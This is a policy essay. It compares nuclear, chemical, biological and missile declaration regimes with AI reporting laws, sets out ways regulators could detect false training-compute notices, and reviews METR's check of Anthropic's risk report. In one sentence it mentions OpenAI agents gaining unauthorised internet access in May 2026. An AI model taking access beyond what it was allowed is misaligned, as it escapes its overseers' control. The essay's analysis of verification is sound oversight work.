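The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers. All its other members must accept *safeguards*, a system of reports and inspections meant to show that they are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each signs an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based on a model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

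The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. If the agreement enters into force on 12 March, for example, the report must describe the material as it stood on 31 March and is due by 30 April. The IAEA builds an inventory from the report and can send inspectors to check what the state reported.

After that the state keeps accounts, much as a bank does. It divides its nuclear sites into areas and reports every change in an area's stock within 30 days of the end of the month. It also measures everything in the area from time to time and sends the result within 30 days. The IAEA can then calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

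M = B + I − D − E

B is the stock at the start of the period, I is what came in, D is what went out, and E is what the staff measured at the end. If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and then measures 1,048 kg, it has 2 kg unaccounted for. No measurement is exact, so inspectors have to decide whether 2 kg is within normal measurement error.

The sender and the receiver of a shipment both record it, so a false entry by one should conflict with the other's record. The EU has no second record for checking a developer's estimate of its training computation, though Biden's order would have provided one in the United States by requiring reports on computing clusters.

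The model agreement lets a state ask to exempt small amounts of nuclear material, weighted by how useful they would be for a bomb. The limit is equivalent to 1 kg of plutonium, 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or 80 kg of uranium enriched to 5%. (*Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.) The limit covers the whole country, so a state can't avoid it by spreading material across several sites. The AI thresholds, by contrast, count every operation equally and apply to each model separately.

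A state must also send a special report "without delay" if it has reason to believe it may have lost more than a set amount of material, or if a change in containment has made unauthorised removal possible, even if nothing is missing. This requirement is much broader than SB 53's incident rule. A similar rule for AI would probably have required OpenAI to report its agents' unauthorised internet access in May 2026.

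The IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. If a state considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors can examine it on the state's premises without taking a copy. An AI regulator could do the same with developers' security plans, so that no single office held them all.

### The Additional Protocol

Material accounts are of little use in detecting a separate, secret programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that annual inspections of declared facilities had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

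A state that adopts the protocol has to report much more than its nuclear material. It must also describe nuclear research that uses no such material, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts (centrifuges enrich uranium), its exports of specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the first declarations are due within 180 days, updates by 15 May each year, and export reports within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

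The IAEA compares what states declare with other information, such as purchasing records and environmental samples. It can also ask an importing state to confirm an export that another state has declared. A state with nothing to report in an entry is asked to write "Nothing to Declare" instead of leaving it blank, so it makes a claim that could prove false. The EU has no equivalent for AI developers, so a company that files nothing has not claimed that it has nothing to report.

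At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols (IAEA, 2025). In 2024, IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities (United Nations, 2025).

### The dispute over Fordow

The IAEA needs to know about a new plant before it opens so it can plan where to put cameras and take measurements. The model agreement calls for design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. It leaves the exact deadline to the *Subsidiary Arrangements*, the detailed technical documents the IAEA agrees on with each state.

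A clause called Code 3.1 sets the deadline. Its original version normally required the information at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) explains that this did not give the IAEA enough time to prepare. The Board changed the rule in 1992, and the modified Code 3.1 requires a state to send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises its construction, whichever comes first.

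Iran agreed to the modified version in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it was going back to the original. On 21 September 2009 it wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused Iran of concealing it.

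The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that inspectors there that October found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet in place. Iran said it had allocated the site to its atomic energy organisation in the second half of 2007 and expected the plant to operate in 2011. But satellite images showed building work from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006.

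Whether Iran's letter was early or late depended on the version of the rule and the date of the decision:

| Rule and starting date | When notice was due | Iran's letter of 21 September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days before nuclear material, expected about March 2011 | About September 2010 | About a year early |
| Decision to build, in the second half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | About two years late |
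| Decision to build, in 2006 | 2006 | About three years late |

Iran relied on the rule in the first row of the table. In its *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*, Iran said it had gone beyond its legal obligations by declaring the plant almost 18 months before nuclear material would arrive. It argued that the modified Code 3.1 didn't bind it because the Iranian parliament had never ratified the change.

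Acton replies that Iran's parliament had never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and that Iran regularly agreed to other changes in them without asking parliament. The IAEA pointed out that under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, neither side can change these arrangements alone. If Iran decided in 2006 to build the plant, its argument fails anyway, because it had not yet claimed to revert to the old rule.

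Iran had a better argument about how serious the breach was. Six months before the Fordow letter, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) found that Iran's refusal to apply the modified rule to two other sites was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the IAEA had accepted the 180-day version as satisfying the safeguards agreement for some 22 years, so the adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that following that version breached the agreement itself. The Board's resolution on Fordow, reproduced in United Nations (2009), likewise called the late notice inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. The UN Security Council weakened Iran's case in 2010 by deciding that Iran must comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including by applying the modified Code 3.1 (United Nations, 2011).

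The AI Act could produce a very similar dispute. A provider that notified the Commission only once its training run was well under way could argue, as Iran did, that it had followed the law and was free to disregard the stricter document, in this case the Commission's guidelines. Its case would be stronger than Iran's because it would never have agreed to the guidelines.

Fordow also shows how hard it is to enforce a deadline that runs from a decision. Inspectors can see when uranium arrives at a plant, but only the state knows when it decided to build. To test Iran's account, the IAEA had to ask for the original drawings and interviews with the designers, and it had satellite images to check the answers against. A company's decision to train a model may leave only a few emails and a booking for chips, with no satellite evidence. The Commission would need to see those records to know whether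 a notice was on time.

Early notice was still worth insisting on, because the IAEA said that without it, the agency had less time to prepare and less confidence that Iran was not building other secret plants. A fixed 180-day notice period would make even less sense for AI, because a company might plan, train and release a model in less time.

### Declarations that nobody can check

Iran resumed applying the modified rule under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) calls Iran the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that doesn't apply the rule. Iran has publicly announced plans for several new reactors since then, but the IAEA has received no early design information for any of them. The announcements showed that Iran planned to build reactors but didn't include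 the information inspectors needed about them.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and inspectors have never visited. A plant's location is among the first things that design information is supposed to include, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

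If the IAEA can't verify that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, its Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't impose fines. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, over a lack of access and of information about enriched uranium. Iran International's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for first time* (2026) notes that Russia and China, which opposed the move, can veto any substantive action in the Council.

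### Chemicals by the tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely. Members had to declare any weapons and weapons factories they had, then destroy them under inspection. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes.

The harder task is to watch civilian industry, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or *schedules*, with Schedule 1 the most dangerous and least useful in industry. States may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out, and no state may have more than a tonne in total. The lower a chemical's risk, the more of it a plant can handle before it has to be declared:

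| Class | Example | Declaration above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2A* | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | Amiton, once a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
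| Other organic chemicals | Formaldehyde | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The UK government (2025) says that the Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals are a tenth of those for inspection. NACWC, India's authority for the convention, lists the inspection thresholds for the other classes. Plants between the declaration and inspection thresholds must file a declaration but aren't normally inspected. Separate EU thresholds for notification and safety duties would work the same way.

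The schedules would be harder to copy for AI. Chemists know what sarin does, so the drafters could set its threshold at a hundred grams and formaldehyde's at 200 tonnes. Nobody can sort AI models this way before they are trained. The closest attempt was Biden's lower threshold for biological models.

States must declare planned activities as well as past ones. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a state must send its first declaration within 30 days of joining. After that, it reports each year's activities within 90 days of the end of the year, and its plans for the next year at least 60 days before that year begins. The state must report any activity added after that at least five days before it starts. It must also give 180 days' notice before a new Schedule 1 facility begins work.

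States send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects a selection of plants each year. The UK government (2016) says most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice, while plants in the two lowest classes get 120 hours. The inspectors compare the site with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. If a state breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, the other members can suspend its rights under the convention, recommend collective measures or take the case to the UN.

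The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, but companies hold most of the information that states must declare. Britain therefore passed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which lets the government require this information from companies and send it to the OPCW. If states ever agreed on a treaty about advanced AI, they could collect reports the same way, using the notices that laws like the AI Act already require.

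### Biological returns without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but did not create an inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information once a year, in returns called *confidence-building measures*, and they expanded the forms in 1991. The returns, due by 15 April, cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

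A small UN office in Geneva collects the returns and circulates them to the other members. It has no authority to check them or to penalise a state that files nothing. Members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have made declarations and visits compulsory, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

In recent years about 100 of the nearly 190 members have filed, far more than in the 1990s. Some of the others, particularly small countries without high-security laboratories, may have nothing to hide and no staff free to fill in the forms. But a missing return from one of them would look the same as one from a country with a secret programme.

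The returns still have some use. When a government lists its defence laboratories every year, its neighbours can compare the list with their own intelligence and ask about unexplained changes. SB 53's framework works a little like this, except that California can sue a large developer over a false statement.

### New START's data exchanges

New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of its two members, the United States and Russia, probably had the most detailed declarations of all. It entered into force in February 2011 and allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads, by its counting rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

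Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged a database of their missiles, launchers, bombers and bases twice a year. Between exchanges they sent notifications, many of them within five days of a change. Each side also gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, so each government could follow a particular one from base to base.

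Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors then picked a missile to examine. The hosts didn't know in advance which one it would be, so any false figure could be discovered. Satellites helped to check the rest of what each side declared, and the treaty prohibited both sides from interfering with them.

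Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In its last data exchange, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In February 2023 it suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. The United States stopped sending its half-yearly data that March and most notifications in June. The two governments had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, and it expired in February 2026.

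### Missile launch notices

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, is a political commitment by more than 140 states to describe their ballistic missile and space rocket programmes every year and to give notice before launches and test flights. Each notice includes the general class of missile or rocket, the launch area, the planned direction and the launch window. Austria runs the office that distributes the notices.

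The notices are meant to prevent an accidental war by assuring other governments that a launch is only a test. The code sets no minimum notice period and has no inspections or penalties. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined.

States with early-warning satellites and radars can easily check these notices, because a large rocket is visible from space within moments of launch. They will know if a subscriber launches one without notice. A training run produces no such signal, though the release of the finished model does.

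### Treaties and AI laws compared

The last three rows concern AI. The entry for Executive Order 14110 describes the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed and never adopted.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Holding nuclear material, or deciding to build a plant | 30 days for accounts; at once for a new plant | IAEA | Inspections, seals and cameras | Report to the UN Security Council |
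| Additional Protocol | Wider nuclear activities and exports | 180 days, then yearly; quarterly for exports | IAEA | Wider access and comparison with other sources | As above |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals above a threshold for their class | Yearly, before and after the event | OPCW | Routine inspections | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures or referral to the UN |
| Biological confidence-building measures | Membership | 15 April each year | Other members | None | None |
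| New START, until 2026 | Holding, moving or changing weapons | Twice a year; days or hours for changes | The other party | Inspections and satellites | None beyond suspension or withdrawal |
| Hague Code | Planned missile or rocket launch | Before launch | Other subscribers | None, though others can see launches | None |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after the developer knows | European Commission | Requests for information and access to the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
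| Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | Quarterly, for the next six months' plans | US Commerce Department | Follow-up questions; power to inspect records | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
| California's SB 53 | Releasing a model, assessing internal risks, or an incident | Launch day; every three months; 15 days | The public, or Cal OES | Investigation by the Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

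The main difference between states and AI developers is that states agreed to the treaties and get something in return. Under New START, Russia disclosed where its missiles were and learned where the American ones were. An AI developer that notifies the Commission doesn't see its competitors' notices, so it has less reason to file willingly, and compliance depends more on the penalty. But reciprocity also made New START fragile. When Russia stopped sending information, the United States had little reason to continue, whereas AI developers must still file even if a competitor doesn't.

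The AI rules have the advantage of being ordinary law, so a government can fine a company, demand its records and take it to court without its permission. The IAEA had no comparable way to enter Iranian sites after Iran passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation. But legal powers help only if officials use them, and none of the three AI rules provides for routine visits like those IAEA and OPCW inspectors make to declared sites.

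The AI rules also have a narrower reach. The IAEA receives reports from nearly every country, but a laboratory in China that builds a model only for the Chinese government would not have to notify the European Commission or California.

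## How are false or missing declarations found?

Officials can check whether a declaration's figures agree with one another, but they need outside evidence to tell whether the figures are true and complete. North Korea, the Soviet Union and Syria all made false declarations about their weapons programmes, and each was exposed in a different way.

### North Korea's 90 grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its initial report, which listed about 90 grams of plutonium. North Korea said it had separated this from damaged fuel rods in a single experiment in March 1990. A bomb takes several kilograms, so by this account the country had far too little to make one.

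Inspectors began work at the Yongbyon nuclear complex later that month. Besides examining the plutonium they were shown, they wiped cloths over equipment in the plant where the scientists had separated it. The dust on such a cloth can reveal when the separation took place. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, with half of it changing every 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so whatever americium a sample contains has built up since:

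A / P = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Here A is the number of americium-241 atoms, P is the number of plutonium-241 atoms left, and t is the number of years since separation. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three about 16. If North Korea's account had been true, every sample would have pointed to March 1990.

North Korea had declared a single experiment in separating plutonium, but the IAEA concluded that it had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the radioactive waste that supposedly came from the same experiment, which suggested that there was more of both elsewhere. American satellite images showed two probable waste stores that North Korea had not declared, one of them hidden under soil and trees.

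In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military, and on 12 March announced it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 1 April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States, but the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

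Inspectors showed within months that North Korea's declaration was false, but they never found out how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence agencies thought it might be enough for one or two bombs. The best evidence was in the waste stores and the reactor's fuel, but in 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel in a way that destroyed the record of how the reactor had run.

### The Soviet Union's biological returns

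The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while expanding the programme that the convention banned. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. When members of the convention began exchanging annual declarations in 1987, the Soviet government listed laboratories that worked with dangerous organisms but disclosed no work on weapons.

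Other governments had been suspicious since April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and nobody from outside could go and check.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a large secret programme that included work on plague. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 the Soviet Union let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites. The hosts evaded questions and restricted what the team could see, but the team left convinced that Pasechnik was right. A second defector, Biopreparat's deputy head Kanatjan Alibekov, gave a much fuller account after he left Russia in 1992.

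By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed. In its return for 1992, Russia declared offensive work from 1946 to March 1992. An American-led team was also able to visit Sverdlovsk, where it mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on 2 April 1979.

That September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow further visits. The visits stopped within a few years, before any foreigner had seen the main military laboratories. The American government has never accepted Russia's account as complete.

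### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta nearly led the United States to begin a bombing campaign against the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 41 facilities at 23 sites. By January 2016 all the declared chemicals had been destroyed, most of them abroad.

The OPCW set up a special team in 2014 to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. The team interviewed Syrian officials, read documents and took samples. Samples from a research centre contained traces connected with the nerve agents sarin and VX that the declaration did not account for. The OPCW found many of Syria's explanations scientifically implausible. By 2021 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times, adding a plant for making the poison ricin, among other things.

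The true part of Syria's declaration also helped expose what was missing. Because Syria had handed over its declared stockpile, the OPCW had samples of the ingredient Syria used to make sarin. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, chemists compared samples from the scene with that ingredient and found the same unusual impurities. This was strong evidence that the sarin came from Syria's own production process, even though Syria had supposedly given up all its chemical weapons.

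Members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but Bashar al-Assad's government never produced a declaration the OPCW could accept. After his government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might contain remains of the programme, several times the number Assad had declared.

### What a false declaration is good for

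| Case | Physical traces | Right of access | Other sources | Statement to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Plutonium dust | Declared sites, but refused at two others | American satellites | One separation, in March 1990 |
| Soviet Union | Pattern of anthrax deaths | None, until it agreed to visits in 1991 | Two defectors | No work on weapons |
| Syria | Nerve-agent traces and impurities | Declared sites, and others with difficulty | Foreign intelligence and samples from attacks | Lists of chemicals, amounts and sites |

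Inspectors were most successful when they could compare a precise statement with physical evidence. North Korea had named a month, so a sample of the wrong age disproved its account. If it had declared only "small-scale experiments in recent years", the same sample would have proved very little. The Soviet declarations were vaguer and nobody had a right to check them, so it took an insider to expose the programme.

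A false declaration can be more useful to inspectors than no declaration. It commits its author to details that later evidence may contradict, and a contradiction justifies asking for more access. Lying to an inspector can also be a breach in itself, which is usually easier to prove than the existence of a weapons programme. None of this helps against a party that has no duty to declare, or one that declares nothing and arouses no suspicion.

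An AI developer that understates its training computation in a notice to the European Commission likewise makes a precise claim that its own records could disprove.

### What the Commission can use

The Commission's power to request information resembles the inspectors' questions. If the Commission doubted a company's estimate of the computing it used, it could ask for the chip bookings, the training logs and the emails in which staff planned the run. To defend a false estimate, the company would have to falsify all of these consistently. But the company chooses which records to search, and it may not have kept the useful ones.

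Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model, or to appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through the provider's interface or by other means, including the source code. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability the provider said it lacked, or that a safeguard doesn't work, but it is a poor way to measure training computation, as the errors in Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores showed. The Commission doesn't appear to have carried out a compulsory evaluation yet.

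The scientific panel can send the Commission an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground suits cases where no notice was filed, because the panel can act without one. Its members would most likely notice a released model whose abilities seemed too good for its supposed size, but they have no obvious way of noticing an unreleased model. No alert seems to have become public so far.

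The remaining source is insiders, who matter as much here as they did in the Soviet case. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has its own reporting tool. But most people who train the largest models work in California. The state's SB 53 protects them if they report to its Attorney General or a federal authority, but it doesn't mention the European Commission. An engineer in San Francisco who told the Commission about a missing notice would need protection from some other law.

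### Accounting for chips and power

Nuclear inspectors calculate how much material is unaccounted for, and a regulator could do the same with computing time. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. It reports using 500,000 of these to serve customers and 200,000 for small experiments, and says it has trained nothing large. That leaves 1.1 million chip-days unaccounted for. At the 4 × 10^14 operations a second used in the earlier example, each chip-day provides about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The missing time would therefore be enough for a training run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

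The company might answer that the chips were idle, which a regulator could check against its electricity use. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the whole cluster would draw 28 megawatts at full load, or about 60 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. A bill showing close to that much use would rule out long idle periods.

It would be harder to disprove a claim that the chips had been serving customers. Power use during a large training run rises and falls in a recognisable pattern, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes these swings and proposes ways of smoothing them out to prevent damage to the electricity grid. A developer that adopted these methods for good engineering reasons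 would also be removing evidence of training.

Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers keep their own records, so a developer could not easily alter every copy. The cloud rule that Biden's order called for would have used these records, but no such rule is in force in the United States, and the AI Act doesn't require data-centre owners to report who is training what. Satellites help to find the sites, and Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of large data centres from images of their cooling equipment and from building permits. A regulator can use these estimates to identify where a big training run could happen, but would need other evidence to establish that one took place.

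### Checking a training run

Researchers have also proposed checks on the training itself. Yonadav Shavit set out the basic method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data and regular copies of the model's weights. An inspector picks short segments at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and sees whether the result matches. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

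1 − (1 − f)^n

An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen segments and comparing the results. If 5% of the segments are false, repeating 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run divided into 10,000 segments, that takes 0.6% of the original computation. The results don't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently each time, so the inspector has to allow some error, and a developer can try to keep false segments within that margin. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested related methods in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) and caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, but they used small language models.

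TOPLOC, a method for checking which model a computer has run, has been tried in practice. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used strangers' computers to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, and needed to know that each computer had run the right model and not a substitute that required less computation. Each machine saved a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and a trusted machine repeated the calculations and compared the results. In experiments by TOPLOC's developers, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But the strangers had joined the project voluntarily, and a developer hiding a training run would not connect its chips to the system.

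In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification that governments might use to check one another, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. If one layer failed or was corrupted, another might still reveal the breach. They acknowledged that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

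| Method | What it might reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Records that contradict a notice | In use in the EU since August 2026 |
| Compulsory model evaluations | Undisclosed abilities or weak safeguards | Legal power, with no known use |
| Scientific-panel alerts | Released models that lack a notice | Legal power, with no known use |
| Whistleblower reports | Hidden runs or ignored test results | Channels open, results unknown |
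| Accounts of chip time | Computing that nobody has explained | Proposed |
| Satellite images and permits | Large data centres | Researchers use them |
| Power patterns | Whether a cluster is training a model | Patterns documented, but no known trial as a check |
| Fingerprints of a model's calculations | Whether a machine ran the stated model | Tested, and used in one training project |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the record of the run is genuine | Tested on small models |

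The most advanced technical methods can show that a declared run is correct. To check that no runs are missing, a regulator would first need to know about all the chips, so the accounts and permits in the table may deserve the most attention.

### METR's test of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators have carried out one unusually thorough check of a published AI disclosure, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this speedup, which the company revised in the months before the check. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect twice the normal pace of progress, so that its models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the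 increase.

In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", and gave METR a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic went on to write there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

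From 12 August to 29 October, METR also studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by that date. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

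The public statement was therefore roughly correct but seriously incomplete. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought the factor might exceed 2. METR found the omission because it had two versions of the same document, much as nuclear inspectors compare a sender's account with a receiver's.

METR's own measurement was less precise than the disputed figure of 1.97. In its main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice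 as quickly", without limiting this to well-specified tasks.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that AI ability jumped once, without a lasting change in the pace of progress, but that unreleased internal models make this much harder to believe. Outsiders who track AI progress through product launches don't have that evidence.

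### The redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that its evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The company said that the details were confidential and could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were commercially sensitive and useful to other laboratories.

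Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing a guide to speeding it up would increase that danger. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular one serves. METR at least had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest.

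METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent, and the terms have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another section of the August report, was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. Anthropic had also allowed METR (2026) to publish criticism in May, when METR said that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. A company that disliked such reviews could stop inviting them, and other developers have no duty to invite any.

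### Anthropic's securities filing

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met.

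Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. That is how it could say in a safety document published a day earlier that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had concluded from METR's public report that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

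There is a good case for counting expectations, because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, and a company that waited for proof would act late. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR had seen some forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted those too.

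Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of it from a filing written for prospective investors. Once such a filing takes effect, people who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement, usually without proving that the company intended to mislead them. This liability gives a company a strong reason to revise a paragraph twice in fifteen days. But it applies only to companies that sell securities to the public, and it protects investors from losses, so companies might never disclose a danger that doesn't threaten the share price.

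### Does SB 53 need a systematic check?

Critics of SB 53 object that California collects descriptions from developers without routinely checking whether they are true. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan made a version of this complaint in August when she said nobody could tell whether companies were complying. The law's safeguards, such as its whistleblower protections and the Attorney General's power to sue, work only if somebody becomes suspicious first.

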